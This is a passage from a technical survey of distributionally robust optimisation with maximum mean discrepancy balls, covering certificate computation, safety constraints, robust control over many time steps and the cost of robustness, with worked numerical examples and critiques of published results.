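The checked points need not be real observations. They can be a grid of possible states in a control problem, random draws from the support domain, or averages or small perturbations of data points. In data augmentation, a model trains on artificial examples and can be misled by one with the wrong label, whereas a checked point only limits how low the majorant can go there. The checked points should include the data points. Otherwise, it may be that no distribution on the checked points is close enough to the data, and then the discretised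 problem has no finite minimum.

In one dimension, a grid can give a proven bound. With a Gaussian kernel, the slope of f is at most ‖f‖/σ, which is 7.9 for the third majorant in the table. The slope of the loss is at most 6.1, and the two limits sum to 14. A grid from −5 to 5 with a spacing of 0.01 has 1,001 points, and every speed in that range is within 0.005 of one. If the condition holds on the grid, the loss can exceed the majorant between grid points by at most 14 × 0.005 = 0.07, and adding 0.07 to f₀ removes any violation. The same grid in ten dimensions would have about 10³⁰ points.

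Row generation starts with a few points and solves the discretised problem. It then searches the support domain for the outcome at which ℓ − f₀ − f is largest, adds that outcome to the points and solves again, repeating until no outcome violates the constraint ℓ ≤ f₀ + f.

The counterexample shows how quickly this can work. Take a support domain from −4 to 4 and keep θ = 0, which by symmetry is the best decision. The first solution is f₀ = f = 0, and the largest violations are at −4 and 4, where the loss is 3. After adding both points, the solution is

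f₀ = 2.01 and f = 2.05·(½k(4, ·) + ½k(−4, ·) − k(0, ·)).

This majorant touches the loss at −4, 0 and 4 and is above it everywhere else, so the procedure stops. The worst-case distribution has 46.5% of its mass at each of −4 and 4 and 7% at 0, and its expected loss is 2.79. The dual bound is also 2.79, since f₀ + f(0) = 0 and ε‖f‖ = 1.124 × 2.48. Adding two points raised the bound from 0 to this exact value.

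Finding the largest violation is often the hard part. It requires maximising over outcomes, and a complicated loss can produce many local maxima. If the search misses the highest one, row generation stops too early and the bound is too low.

The other way to reduce the work is to use fewer bumps in f. Li and colleagues combine row generation with such a reduced expansion for a related problem, and prove a limit on how much worse the resulting solution can be. Using fewer bumps leaves fewer functions to choose from, so the lowest bound rises, but it is still valid as long as the majorant condition holds everywhere. The computed bound falls if fewer points are checked, and it may no longer be valid. It is therefore safer to simplify f than to check fewer points when computing time is short.

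Zhu and colleagues also replace the constraint with a penalty, adding to the objective the average violation over the M points divided by a small number α. With f = 0 and the data as the checked points, this becomes the conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure in finance that averages the loss over the worst fraction α of cases. In general, the penalty is equivalent to letting the worst-case distribution put at most 1/(αM) of its mass on any one checked point, so a single dangerous outcome has little effect unless α is below 1/M. For small α, Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in performance from the constrained version, but the penalty allows violations, so its solution also needs checking.

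### Random features and neural networks

With hundreds of thousands of images, even the reduced problem is too large for a standard solver, and the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. For such problems Zhu and colleagues propose stochastic functional gradient DRO, or SFG-DRO. It replaces the semi-infinite constraint with a condition on an average,

E[max(ℓ(θ, ζ) − f₀ − f(ζ), 0)] ≤ 0,

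where ζ is a random point from a distribution that gives every region of the support domain a positive probability. The quantity inside the average is never negative. If the loss is continuous, the average is zero only if there is no violation anywhere.

Each round of training has the following steps:

1. Draw a small batch of data and a set of random points ζ.
2. Represent f as a weighted sum of random features, which are cosine waves with random frequencies and phases. Their weights take the place of the kernel coefficients.
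3. Estimate the gradients of the dual objective and of the average violation.
4. Update θ, f₀ and the weights of f.

For the last step, Zhu and colleagues used an algorithm by Lan and Zhou. Each update reduces the violation if the estimated violation is above a threshold, and otherwise reduces the objective. The threshold shrinks as training continues. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, using 500 random features, 3,000 random points per round and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network became more resistant to altered images.

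These approximations weaken the certificate in two ways. First, the average violation can be small even when a serious violation remains. If the loss exceeds the majorant by 5 in a region that contains one random point in 10,000, the average violation is 0.0005, yet a distribution in the ball could still put a large share of its mass in that region. Second, the space of 784-pixel images contains a vast number of such regions, and 3,000 random points miss almost all of them.

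The random features also replace the Gaussian kernel with an approximation, which, with 500 features, can distinguish distributions only by 500 averages. The dual bound remains valid for a ball defined with this approximate kernel, provided that the user chooses the features in advance and sets the radius for the new kernel. With the usual scaling, k(x, x) can be as large as 2 instead of 1, so the concentration bound gives a sampling radius √2 times as large.

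One can compute a certificate for a network after training it. Once the weights are fixed, finding f₀ and f is a convex problem, so one can solve it again with more features and many more checked points.

### Adversarially robust kernel smoothing

The methods above search for a majorant and may end up with a function that is not quite one. Adversarially robust kernel smoothing, also by Zhu and colleagues, constructs a majorant with a formula:

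ℓᵏ(x) = the largest value of ℓ(u)·k(u, x) over all outcomes u.

Since k(x, x) = 1, choosing u = x gives ℓ(x), so ℓᵏ is never below ℓ. Training minimises the average of ℓᵏ over the data by finding the maximising u for each data point and adjusting the model to reduce its loss at that u. The method becomes average-case optimisation as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, and worst-case robust optimisation as the bandwidth grows without limit.

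If the loss is positive and the kernel is Gaussian, the inner search can maximise the logarithm of the objective, log ℓ(u) − (u − x)²/(2σ²). If the gradient of log ℓ changes at a rate of at most L and σ² is below 1/L, this function is strictly concave, and the search is easy because any local maximum is also the global maximum. With a larger bandwidth σ, a gradient search may stop at a lower local maximum, and the computed value of ℓᵏ is then too low.

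In the running example with σ = 1, the formula has an exact solution, ℓᵏ(x) = 10·exp(−(x − 3)²/4), which is a wider bump at the resonance. Its average under P is 1.82, but this is not a certificate for the MMD ball because the objective has no ε‖f‖ term. The method's own certificate concerns the logarithm of the loss. Adding the missing term gives a valid MMD bound if ℓᵏ belongs to the RKHS. Here it does, with a norm of 10.7, so the bound is 1.82 + 0.326 × 10.7 ≈ 5.3. This is looser than the bound of 4.0 obtained by using the loss itself as the majorant. The advantage of kernel smoothing is speed, since it needs neither an explicit f nor a list of checked points, and it works with large image networks.

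### The norm bound

When the loss belongs to the RKHS, the simplest majorant is the loss itself, with f₀ = 0. The dual bound then becomes the upper limit from the earlier sections,

E_R[ℓ] ≤ (average loss over the data) + ε‖ℓ‖.

Staib and Jegelka derive this bound by enlarging the ambiguity set to include every function in the RKHS within ε of the embedding of the data, not only the embeddings of probability distributions. The maximum over this set is at μ_P̂ + (ε/‖ℓ‖)·ℓ. In the running example, this keeps all of P in place and adds a mass of 0.326 at the resonance, for a total mass of 1.326. A probability distribution must have a total mass of 1, which is why the bound is 4.0 and the true maximum only about 3.4.

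The bound can be much looser than this. Suppose the resonance were beneficial, with a loss of −10·exp(−(ξ − 3)²/2). This loss is never positive, so neither is the worst-case risk. But its norm is still 10, and the bound is −0.745 + 3.26 ≈ 2.5. This happens because the enlarged set allows negative mass at speed 3, where P has very little mass to remove. The bound also keeps growing with the radius after the worst-case risk has reached its maximum. In the running example, it exceeds 10, the largest possible loss, once ε is above 0.93.

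Minimising the norm bound over θ means minimising the average loss plus a penalty. This is regularisation, a common way to keep machine learning models from fitting noise, and the radius is the regularisation strength. Regularisation penalties usually shrink as the dataset grows, but a radius of ε_N + Δ keeps the penalty at Δ‖ℓ‖ or more however large the dataset is.

The penalty applies to the norm of the loss, while standard kernel methods penalise the norm of the model. In kernel ridge regression, a model g predicts a target h and the loss is (g − h)². Even if g and h are in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, the loss may not be. Staib and Jegelka show that the product of two functions from this RKHS belongs to the RKHS with bandwidth σ/√2, where its norm is at most the product of their original norms. The norm of the loss in that space is therefore at most (‖g‖ + ‖h‖)², so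 keeping the model's norm small also limits the penalty.

From this they obtain a bound on the expected error that holds for every model at once. If neither ‖g‖ nor ‖h‖ exceeds Λ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected squared error is at most the average over the data plus

(8Λ²/√N)·(1 + √(log(1/δ)/2)).

The standard bound for kernel ridge regression differs only by a factor of ½ in front of the square root. With δ = 0.05, the added term is 38% larger than in the standard bound, which is a small increase given that the proof needs only the MMD ball and the product rule. The analysis also suggests penalising the norm of g² as well as the norm of g.

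The penalty is also related to the variance of the loss. In the restricted problem, where the worst-case distribution can only reweight the data points, the penalty has an explicit formula if the radius ε is small enough. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, the penalty approaches ε√N times the standard deviation of the loss over the data. The formula assumes that no weight becomes negative, which requires every data point's loss to be no more than 1/(ε√N) standard deviations below the average. This condition is strict. With the concentration bound's radius of about 3.45/√N, the threshold is 0.29 standard deviations below the average. Most datasets contain losses lower than that, so the formula usually overstates the worst case among reweightings.

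### Losses outside the RKHS

The RKHS of the Gaussian kernel contains only infinitely differentiable functions, so it excludes many common losses that have a kink, such as the one in the counterexample. The norm bound does not apply to these losses, but the dual does, because only the majorant has to be in the RKHS. In the counterexample, a majorant with a norm of 2.48 gave the exact worst-case risk.

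If the kernel is universal and the loss continuous, the RKHS contains a function g within η of the loss everywhere. Then g + η is a majorant, and the certificate is the average of g over the data plus η + ε‖g‖. Reducing η usually increases ‖g‖, so the smallest η rarely gives the tightest certificate.

A deliberately loose majorant can also give a valid certificate. With a bandwidth of σ = 2, the bump in the running example is too narrow to belong to the RKHS, and the radius needed to cover Q becomes 0.293. The wider bump 10·exp(−(ξ − 3)²/5) is above the loss everywhere, with an average of 2.34 under P and a norm of 11.2. It gives a certificate of 2.34 + 0.293 × 11.2 ≈ 5.6, which is looser than the 3.43 available at σ = 1.

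### Checking and correcting a certificate

Whatever method produced the solution, one can test the majorant condition and repair it without solving the problem again:

1. Fix the decision θ, the constant f₀ and the function f that the solver returned.
2. Draw many fresh points from the support domain, and compute ℓ − f₀ − f at each of them and at the data points.
3. Start a gradient search from the points with the highest values and look for still higher ones within the support domain.
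4. Let V be the highest value found. Add V to f₀, which raises the certificate by V.

If V is the true maximum, the new f₀ + f is a majorant and the certificate is valid. In the counterexample, the search finds V = 3 at the ends of the domain, so the certificate rises from 0 to 3 without further optimisation. This is close to the exact value of 2.79. If V is negative, the original majorant was higher than necessary and the certificate can fall by |V|.

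Random points alone can miss the largest violations. If none of 3,000 independent points has a value above V, one can be 95% confident that points with values above V occupy at most 0.1% of the support domain, as measured by the sampling distribution. But the worst-case distribution can differ from the sampling distribution, and at a radius of 0.326 the ball allows at least 23% of the mass to move into that 0.1%. The gradient search makes such a miss less likely, but only an exhaustive method, such as a grid combined with a limit on the slope, can rule it out.

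A lower bound on the worst-case risk is also useful, and Zhu and colleagues describe two ways to compute one for a fixed decision. The first chooses the worst weights on a set of sampled points, which is a convex problem. The second moves the data points themselves within the MMD limit, which is not convex but can always start from the unmoved data. The points with the highest values in the search are good candidates for the first method. If either method finds a distribution in the ball whose expected loss is above the certificate, the certificate is wrong. If the lower bound is close to the certificate, as with 3.38 and 3.43 in the running example, a better solver could barely improve the certificate, and any further reduction requires a smaller radius, another kernel or a narrower support domain.

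## Safety constraints and decisions over many time steps

The certificates so far limit an average loss. Engineers often need something else, which is that a failure should be rare. Write g(θ, ξ) for a function that is positive exactly when the outcome ξ violates a safety requirement under the decision θ. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation to α:

P[g(θ, ξ) > 0] ≤ α.

Nemmour and colleagues require the same limit for every distribution in an MMD ball:

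R[g(θ, ξ) > 0] ≤ α for every R with MMD(R, P̂) ≤ ε.

The probability of violating a constraint is the expected value of a loss that equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the dual problem from the previous section still applies.

Suppose the machine in the running example has a cut-out that stops it above a speed c, and the owner accepts a stop in up to 5% of cases. Then g(c, ξ) = ξ − c, and under P the lowest acceptable setting is c = 1.645. Under Q the speed exceeds that setting in 12.6% of cases.

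### How small the ball has to be

If any outcome in the support domain violates the requirement, the worst-case probability of a violation is at least ε/√2, because a radius of ε allows that share of the probability mass to move anywhere in the domain. A 5% limit can therefore be met only if ε is at most 0.071. Under the concentration bound, a radius that small requires about 2,400 observations and includes no allowance for a shift. With the allowance of 0.217 that covers Q, the worst-case probability is at least 15% however much data there is. The 5% limit can then be met only by a setting that no speed in the support domain exceeds.

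An MMD ball that covers even a modest shift is thus poorly suited to certifying that violations are rare. It can be used to certify a looser limit on how often they occur, or a decision under which they are impossible.

### Conditional value-at-risk

The exact robust chance constraint is hard to solve, partly because the set of acceptable decisions need not be convex even when g is convex in θ. Nemmour and colleagues replace it with a limit on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of g over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

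CVaR = the smallest value of t + E[max(g − t, 0)]/α over all numbers t.

If the worst 5% of outcomes average zero or less, at most 5% of outcomes can be positive, so CVaR ≤ 0 implies the chance constraint. The reverse is not true. Under P, the CVaR constraint raises the cut-out from 1.645 to 2.06, which the speed exceeds only 2.0% of the time. Under Q, the speed exceeds this higher cut-out 5.9% of the time, so the margin nearly covers the shift, but only by luck. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, call the conservatism of this relaxation irreducible, and in this example it remains even though P is known exactly.

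For a fixed t, max(g − t, 0) is an ordinary loss, so its worst-case average has a dual form with a majorant. Nemmour and colleagues optimise over θ, t and the majorant together, and enforce the majorant condition only at the N data points. The resulting problem is convex whenever g is convex in θ.

As in the previous section, this shortcut protects only against reweightings of the data. Once ε reaches √2·α, a reweighting can put a mass of α on the worst data point. The constraint then requires g ≤ 0 at every data point, and increasing the radius further has no effect.

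Nemmour and colleagues do prove a guarantee for the shortcut. If g and the majorant lie between −M/2 and M/2, and the radius is at least the concentration bound, then with high probability the CVaR under P is at most

M·√(2·log(1/δ)/N).

The printed bound appears to lack a factor of 1/α, which comes from the definition of CVaR. With α = δ = 0.05 and M = 2, the slack at 100 observations is 0.49 as printed and 9.8 after correction. Since g never exceeds 1 in this case, the corrected bound is uninformative with fewer than about 9,600 observations. The proof also assumes that the solution was chosen before seeing the data, although a uniform version is possible according to a remark.

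Adding a shift allowance to the radius does not extend this guarantee to Q. The larger radius covers the change in the majorant's average, but the data limit the loss's excess over the majorant only under P. The loss could far exceed the majorant at outcomes that are rare under P but more common under Q. Protection against a shift therefore requires the majorant condition to hold on the whole support domain.

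The portfolio experiment described earlier tests only sampling error, since the training and test draws come from the same normal distribution. It reports the CVaR of the constraint function and the return, but not a violation rate. The uncertain factors are normal and hence unbounded, so the exact worst-case CVaR would be infinite for any portfolio that invests anything. The method finds useful portfolios because it checks only the data points.

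In a second experiment, Nemmour and colleagues controlled an object's acceleration to steer it past a curved boundary, which makes the constraint non-convex. They gave the planner 40 samples of the random disturbance. They plotted 30 simulated paths and described constraint satisfaction as high, but again gave no rate.

### Learning how a system moves

When decisions follow one another, each action affects the state in which the next decision is made. Write x for the current state and a for the action. The conditional mean embedding is the function that assigns to each pair (x, a) the kernel mean embedding of the next state's distribution. Given m recorded transitions from (xᵢ, aᵢ) to a next state xᵢ⁺, the usual estimate is a weighted sum of bumps at the recorded next states,

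μ̂(x, a) = β₁·k(x₁⁺, ·) + … + β_m·k(x_m⁺, ·), with β = (K + mλI)⁻¹κ.

Here K is the matrix of similarities between the recorded state-action pairs, I is the identity matrix, and κ lists the similarities of those pairs to (x, a). The number λ > 0 controls regularisation. Records that resemble (x, a) usually receive the largest weights. This method is kernel ridge regression, except that it predicts an embedding instead of a number.

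The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the estimate may not be the embedding of any distribution. If the kernel on states and actions is Gaussian, all the weights approach zero far from the data, and so does the estimate. A ball of radius 0.8 around the zero function contains N(0, 1), whose embedding has length 0.76, but excludes every point mass, whose embedding has length 1. In a region with no data, such a ball would rule out a deterministic next state without any evidence against it.

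### Robust dynamic programming

Romao, Hota and Abate (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems*, put an MMD ball around the conditional mean embedding at every state and action. The centre of the ball thus moves with the action, whereas many earlier methods used the same set everywhere. To find the policy with the best guaranteed probability of staying safe, they work backwards from the last step:

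1. Give every safe state the value 1 and every unsafe state the value 0.
2. Go back one step. For each safe state and each action, find the lowest expected value of the next state over the ball.
3. Choose the action for which this lowest value is highest, and record it as the new value of the state. Unsafe states keep the value 0.
4. Repeat until the first step.

When the aim is to minimise a running cost rather than meet a safety requirement, the same recursion adds the cost of each step, and the action is chosen to minimise the highest expected total over the ball. Romao and colleagues prove that, under continuity and compactness conditions, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. One step of their proof relies on the false claim that every function in the RKHS is the embedding of a distribution. The zero function is a counterexample, but the compactness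 they need follows without the claim when the state space is closed and bounded.

The recursion allows a new worst-case distribution at every step, so small reductions in the guaranteed probability of safety compound. A radius that seems small enough for one decision can therefore give a useless guarantee over many. With a ball of radius 0.1 around the true distribution, for example, at least 7% of the probability mass can move to an unsafe state at each step, so over 18 steps the guaranteed probability of safety cannot exceed 0.93¹⁸, or about 27%.

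Romao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cooling unit that had to keep a temperature between 19 °C and 22 °C for 90 minutes, in steps of five minutes. They used 7,000 recorded transitions from the same simulator as the control problem, so the experiment concerns only sampling error. The computed probability of safety fell as they increased the radius.

They use the norm bound from the previous section to compute the lowest expected value. But the value function initially jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the safe set, so it is not in the RKHS of any continuous kernel, and they still estimate a norm for it by regression. Gracia and Lahijanian point out that this estimate grows with the number of points in the approximation, which pushes the computed safety towards zero.

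Their own method avoids the norm. It divides the state space into regions and treats the probabilities of moving to each region as the unknowns. At each step it minimises the expected value over all probabilities whose embedding lies within a given radius of the estimate. This is a convex problem with one quadratic constraint, and the value function can have any shape. The radius is the sum of the learning error, the variation of the estimate within a region, and the distance from points in a region to its centre.

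The table gives their results for a safety problem of 15 steps on the same kind of temperature control, averaged over safe starting temperatures.

| Regions | Computed safety, norm method | Computed safety, region method | Simulated safety, norm method | Simulated safety, region method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.250 | 0.064 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.612 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
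| 1,000 | 0 | 0.712 | 0.610 | 0.990 |

With 1,000 regions, finding the policy took about 220 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for the norm method. The guarantee of 0.712 is still far below the simulated 0.990, and it holds only if the learning error is small. Gracia and Lahijanian derive an explicit bound for this error. For their kernel, which equals 100 at identical points, the sampling part of the bound would be 0.41 at 95% confidence, even if all 7,000 transitions for an action had started from one state. The experiments used smaller values, between 0.023 and 0.09, so the computed probabilities are guarantees only if the true error is no larger than these values. This test also had no distribution shift.

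### Carrying a ball forward in time

Dynamic programming uses a new ball at every step, but a planner may instead want a single ball for the state's distribution several steps ahead. *Propagating Kernel Ambiguity Sets in Nonlinear Data-driven Dynamics Models* (Zhu, 2023) shows how to compute one. The state's dynamics can be arbitrarily nonlinear, because the operator that maps the embedding of the current distribution to the embedding of the next is linear. The planner can learn this operator from recorded transitions.

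Let A be the norm of the learned operator, meaning the largest factor by which it can stretch a function in the RKHS. Let F be the norm of the difference between the learned operator and the true one. If the predicted embedding μ̂ᵢ is within ρᵢ of the true embedding μᵢ at step i, two errors enter the next prediction:

1. The learned operator acts on an embedding that is already wrong by up to ρᵢ, which contributes at most A·ρᵢ.
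2. The operator is itself wrong, which contributes at most F·‖μᵢ‖, and hence at most F·(‖μ̂ᵢ‖ + ρᵢ).

The new radius is their sum:

ρᵢ₊₁ = (A + F)·ρᵢ + F·‖μ̂ᵢ‖.

The recursion is safer to use than the closed-form sums in the paper, which start one term too late and leave out the latest operator error.

Suppose the initial radius is 0.1 and the operator error F is 0.05. Suppose also that the machine's predicted speed keeps the distribution N(0, 1), so that ‖μ̂ᵢ‖ = 0.76.

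| Norm A of the learned operator | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.243 | 0.536 | 1.137 |

With A = 2, the ball at step 3 contains a distribution with 95% of its mass at the resonance, so the ball is almost useless. With A = 0.5, the operator shrinks old errors faster than new ones arrive, and the radius settles at 0.084. In general, the radius settles only if A + F is below 1.

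Stable dynamics do not ensure this. If a system has a stationary distribution, the true operator leaves that distribution's embedding unchanged, so the operator's norm is at least 1. Suppose that the next speed is half the current one plus normal noise with variance 0.75. This system is very stable, and the distance between N(0.5, 1) and the stationary distribution N(0, 1) falls from 0.217 to 0.109, 0.055 and 0.027 in three steps. Yet the norm of the true operator is √2, because the system brings widely scattered speeds closer together, and a concentrated distribution has an embedding with a larger norm than a scattered one. Even with no operator error, the recursion would turn a radius of 0.217 into 0.307, 0.434 and 0.614 over the same three steps.

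To benefit from the stability, one would have to show that the dynamics shrink the distances between the relevant distributions, and replace A with the factor by which they shrink. This factor is about 0.5 for the shift in this example, as in the first row of the table. Zhu assumes a form of exponential stability, but in a mean-square norm instead of the RKHS norm that the recursion uses. Regularisation can also bring A below 1, but Zhu's F measures the distance to a regularised version of the true operator, so the ball then omits the error that regularisation introduces.

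The recursion can accommodate a distribution shift. A shift in the starting distribution only increases the initial radius. If the dynamics themselves change, so that each next-state distribution moves by up to Δ in MMD, the recursion must include an extra Δ at every step. With A = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the radius settles at 0.31 instead of 0.084.

The remaining difficulty is finding F. Zhu gives a concentration bound, but it is too loose to use. With 250 trajectories, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the factor in front of the bound is 47, and it multiplies terms that grow as λ shrinks. The alternative is a bootstrap, which is only approximately valid, as it was for a static radius. One relearns the operator from each resample of the recorded transitions, computes the norm of its difference from the original operator, and takes the 95% quantile of these norms as F. This is done only once, before the recursion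 starts.

Zhu tested it on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion with a continual pull towards zero. The bootstrap error fell roughly as the number of samples to the power −0.4, and it approached an error estimated from 5,000 fresh samples of the same process. These tests again involve only sampling error, and they don't involve control. Zhu describes using such models for closed-loop robust control, where actions respond to what has happened, as an open problem.

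### Planning a path around another vehicle

Rahaman and colleagues did test an actual distribution shift. In their simulations, a vehicle approaches a slower one in the same lane and must get past it, and in some runs another slow vehicle is in the next lane. The training data came from cooperative vehicles, which change lanes to avoid a collision. The tests also included neutral vehicles, which do not try to avoid one, and adversarial vehicles, which try to cause one by changing their speed twice as much as the approaching vehicle does.

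The comparison covers three planners, each planning eight steps of 0.1 seconds ahead. The first assumes that the other vehicle keeps its velocity. The second predicts the vehicle's position with a conditional mean embedding that takes the planned path into account. The third, the robust planner, puts an MMD ball around that prediction and limits the worst-case CVaR of coming too close, over all distributions in the ball.

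Over 25 runs of each scenario with random starting conditions, the smallest distance between the vehicles stayed close to the safety threshold with the constant-velocity planner and was slightly larger with the contextual one. With the robust planner, it grew as the radius increased. In the individual runs plotted in the study, the constant-velocity planner collided, while the robust planner changed lanes much earlier and avoided a collision. The study reports distances and computing times, but not collision rates, path lengths or travel times. It therefore supports the claim that a larger radius keeps the vehicles further apart, but not any particular reduction in accidents.

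The measured shifts were very large. Rahaman and colleagues report an MMD of 0.62 between cooperative and neutral behaviour and 1.67 between cooperative and adversarial behaviour. The second figure exceeds the Gaussian kernel's maximum of √2, so these are probably squared distances, which would make the distances 0.79 and 1.29. Even a ball of radius 0.79 around a distribution lets 56% of its mass move anywhere.

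The planner does not protect against every distribution in such a ball, because it uses the same shortcut as Nemmour and colleagues. Each training set has eight recorded positions, all from cooperative vehicles, so the worst case cannot include a place where no cooperative vehicle went. The extra distance in the neutral and adversarial tests is therefore encouraging evidence for a heuristic, but it is not formally guaranteed.

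The robust planner also took much longer than the other two to compute each plan. Its computing time rose with the radius and grew roughly in proportion to the number of training points. Rahaman and colleagues suggest faster code or, failing that, running the robust planner less often and using a simple safety filter to prevent collisions between its updates.

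## Measuring what the extra protection costs

Extra protection can reduce performance under the distribution that actually occurs. Theory gives an upper limit on this reduction, but the limit is often far too high, so one also has to measure the reduction on the problem at hand. In the driving simulations of Rahaman and colleagues, journey times would have shown it.

Protection can only cost something if there is a decision to make, so the running example needs one. Suppose the designer can fit a damper of strength θ, between 0 and 1, that removes a fraction θ of the vibration loss f and costs 5θ². The total loss is

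ℓ(θ, ξ) = (1 − θ)·f(ξ) + 5θ².

If the expected vibration loss is m, the best strength is m/10, which is 0.07 under P and 0.15 under Q. The damper's price is the same under every distribution, so it cancels in the difference between two expectations. The relevant norm is therefore 10(1 − θ).

### An upper limit on the cost

An earlier section compared the robust decision θ̂ with the best decision for Q. The same argument works for any alternative θ′, such as the average-case decision or whatever the owner does now. If the ball contains Q, then

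E_Q[ℓ(θ̂, ξ)] ≤ E_Q[ℓ(θ′, ξ)] + 2ε‖ℓ(θ′, ·)‖.

The factor 2ε is the largest possible distance between two distributions in the ball, and it is larger than necessary if Q is close to the data. Every distribution in the ball is within ε of the data, so ε + MMD(P̂, Q) can replace 2ε. If no shift occurs, the data are within ε_N of the target with probability at least 1 − δ, and the robust decision is worse than θ′ by at most

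(2ε_N + Δ)·‖ℓ(θ′, ·)‖.

The shift allowance therefore adds at most Δ‖ℓ(θ′, ·)‖ to the limit. With 1,000 observations, Δ = 0.217 and a norm of 10, the limit rises from 2.2 to 4.4.

These limits grow linearly with the radius, but the actual increase in expected loss may not. In the damper example, minimising the norm bound gives a strength equal to the average-case strength plus ε. If the sample average equals the true average, this raises the expected loss under P by exactly 5ε². A small radius then adds very little loss, because the expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum, but tripling the radius makes the increase nine times as large.

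The table gives the expected total loss under P, Q and two larger shifts, for the average-case decision (radius 0) and three robust ones.

| Radius | Damper strength | P = N(0, 1) | Q = N(0.5, 1) | N(1, 1) | N(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 2.44 | 6.57 |
| 0.109 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 2.29 | 5.94 |
| 0.326 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 2.36 | 5.04 |
| 0.594 | 0.67 | 2.48 | 2.73 | 3.10 | 4.58 |

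The radius of 0.326 covers both sampling error and the shift to Q, but the damper chosen with it does worse under Q than one chosen with no protection. Solving for the exact worst case instead of using the norm bound would reduce the strength to 0.34 and the loss under Q to 1.56, which is still above 1.40. The stronger damper is worthwhile only if the expected vibration loss rises above about 2.4. That would happen if the mean speed rose by about 0.9, nearly twice the planned shift, or under some distributions that are as close to P as Q is but put more mass at the resonance.

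For this radius, the theoretical limit on the gap between the robust decision and the best one for Q is 5.6. The actual gap is 0.32.

### How the limit depends on the alternatives

The main result of *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Zeng and Lam, is that the limit depends on the norm of the best model's loss, not on the number of other candidates. In average-case optimisation, the data determine which model is chosen, so the usual proof bounds the difference between the sample average and the true expectation for all candidates at once. This bound is larger for a richer class of models. In robust optimisation, the worst-case risk already accounts for that difference, so only the best model's loss remains in the limit. Zeng and Lam acknowledge that the class still matters because adding models can change which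 one is best, and hence the norm.

The robust bound can also be worse than the usual one. It implicitly covers every function in the RKHS whose norm is no larger than that of the best loss, which is more than necessary if there are only a few candidates. For two candidates with losses between 0 and 10 and 1,000 observations, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages, limits the average-case decision's gap to 0.86 with 95% probability, while the robust bound for a norm of 10 is 2.18.

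Zeng and Lam extend the result to distribution shift in an appendix, where they argue that the advantage over average-case optimisation grows with the shift. This is because the average-case bound multiplies the distance between P and Q by the largest norm of any candidate's loss, while the robust bound multiplies it only by the norm of the best decision's loss.

This compares two upper limits, and the decision with the lower limit can still have the higher expected loss. If we ignore sampling error in the damper example and set the radius to exactly 0.217, the limits on the gap are 3.7 for the robust decision and 4.0 for the average-case one. The actual expected losses under Q are 1.48 for the robust decision and 1.40 for the average-case one, so the average-case decision is better.

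The result is also much weaker if the best loss is outside the RKHS. Zeng and Lam approximate it by a function in the RKHS with norm at most R, and for a class of smooth losses their approximation error is a constant times (log R)^(−d/16), where d is the number of variables. For one variable and R = 1,000, (log R)^(−d/16) is still 0.89. They note that knowing more about the loss could give a faster rate.

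Their simulation shows that a large radius need not increase the expected loss. The loss is ½‖θ − v‖² + z·(θ − v), where the learner knows v and each of the five coordinates of z is uniform between −B and B. Choosing θ = v gives a loss of zero whatever z is. The average-case method moves away from v because the sample average of z is never exactly zero. With B = 100 and 200 observations, its expected loss exceeded the minimum by an amount on the order of 10, while the robust method's excess was below 10⁻²⁰. With B = 1 and 50 observations, the robust method's excess stayed near zero for every radius from 0.5 to 1.

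If the ball contains any distribution under which z averages zero, the worst-case risk of θ is at least ½‖θ − v‖², so θ = v is the robust choice. Once the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution, enlarging it further does not change this choice.

But suppose there is one variable and z is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean ½. The best decision is then θ = v − ½, with an expected loss of −⅛. If the ball still contains a distribution with mean zero, the robust decision stays at v and gives up that gain. The simulation therefore favours robustness, because its safest decision is also the best on average. It includes no distribution shift. For the comparison across sample sizes, Zeng and Lam used the best radius from a range. They say that the simulation tests their theory and is not a guide to choosing a radius in practice.

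The other studies they review had mixed results. Several found that robust training reduced average performance, but one found that it could lower the error when there was very little training data.

### A loose certificate or a poor decision

The certificate and the decision can fail separately, a distinction that Zeng and Lam also make.

The table shows certificates for the machine without a damper, again with 1,000 observations and a sample average equal to the true average. The true expected loss under Q is 1.48, and no distribution can give an expected loss above 10.

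| Radius | What the radius allows for | Worst-case risk | Certificate from the norm bound | Certificate divided by true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.109 | Sampling error | 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.326 | Sampling error and the exact shift | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.594 | Sampling error and movements of up to 0.5 | 5.3 to 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Some of the looseness comes from the norm bound, which *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* says is what analyses of MMD sets usually study. At a radius of 0.326, solving the dual problem instead would remove about 0.6 of the excess. The other 1.9 comes from distributions in the ball that are worse than Q.

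The smallest radius gives a valid bound even though Q is outside its ball. A ball that contains Q guarantees a valid bound, but the bound only has to allow for the increase in expected loss. That increase is 0.74, so with a norm of 10 any radius above 0.074 is enough. Most of the shift from P to Q is in directions of the RKHS that hardly affect this loss.

Nobody could rely on this in advance. The first section's mixture of 82% P and 18% at the resonance is as far from P as Q is, but its expected loss is 2.43, above the certificate of 1.8.

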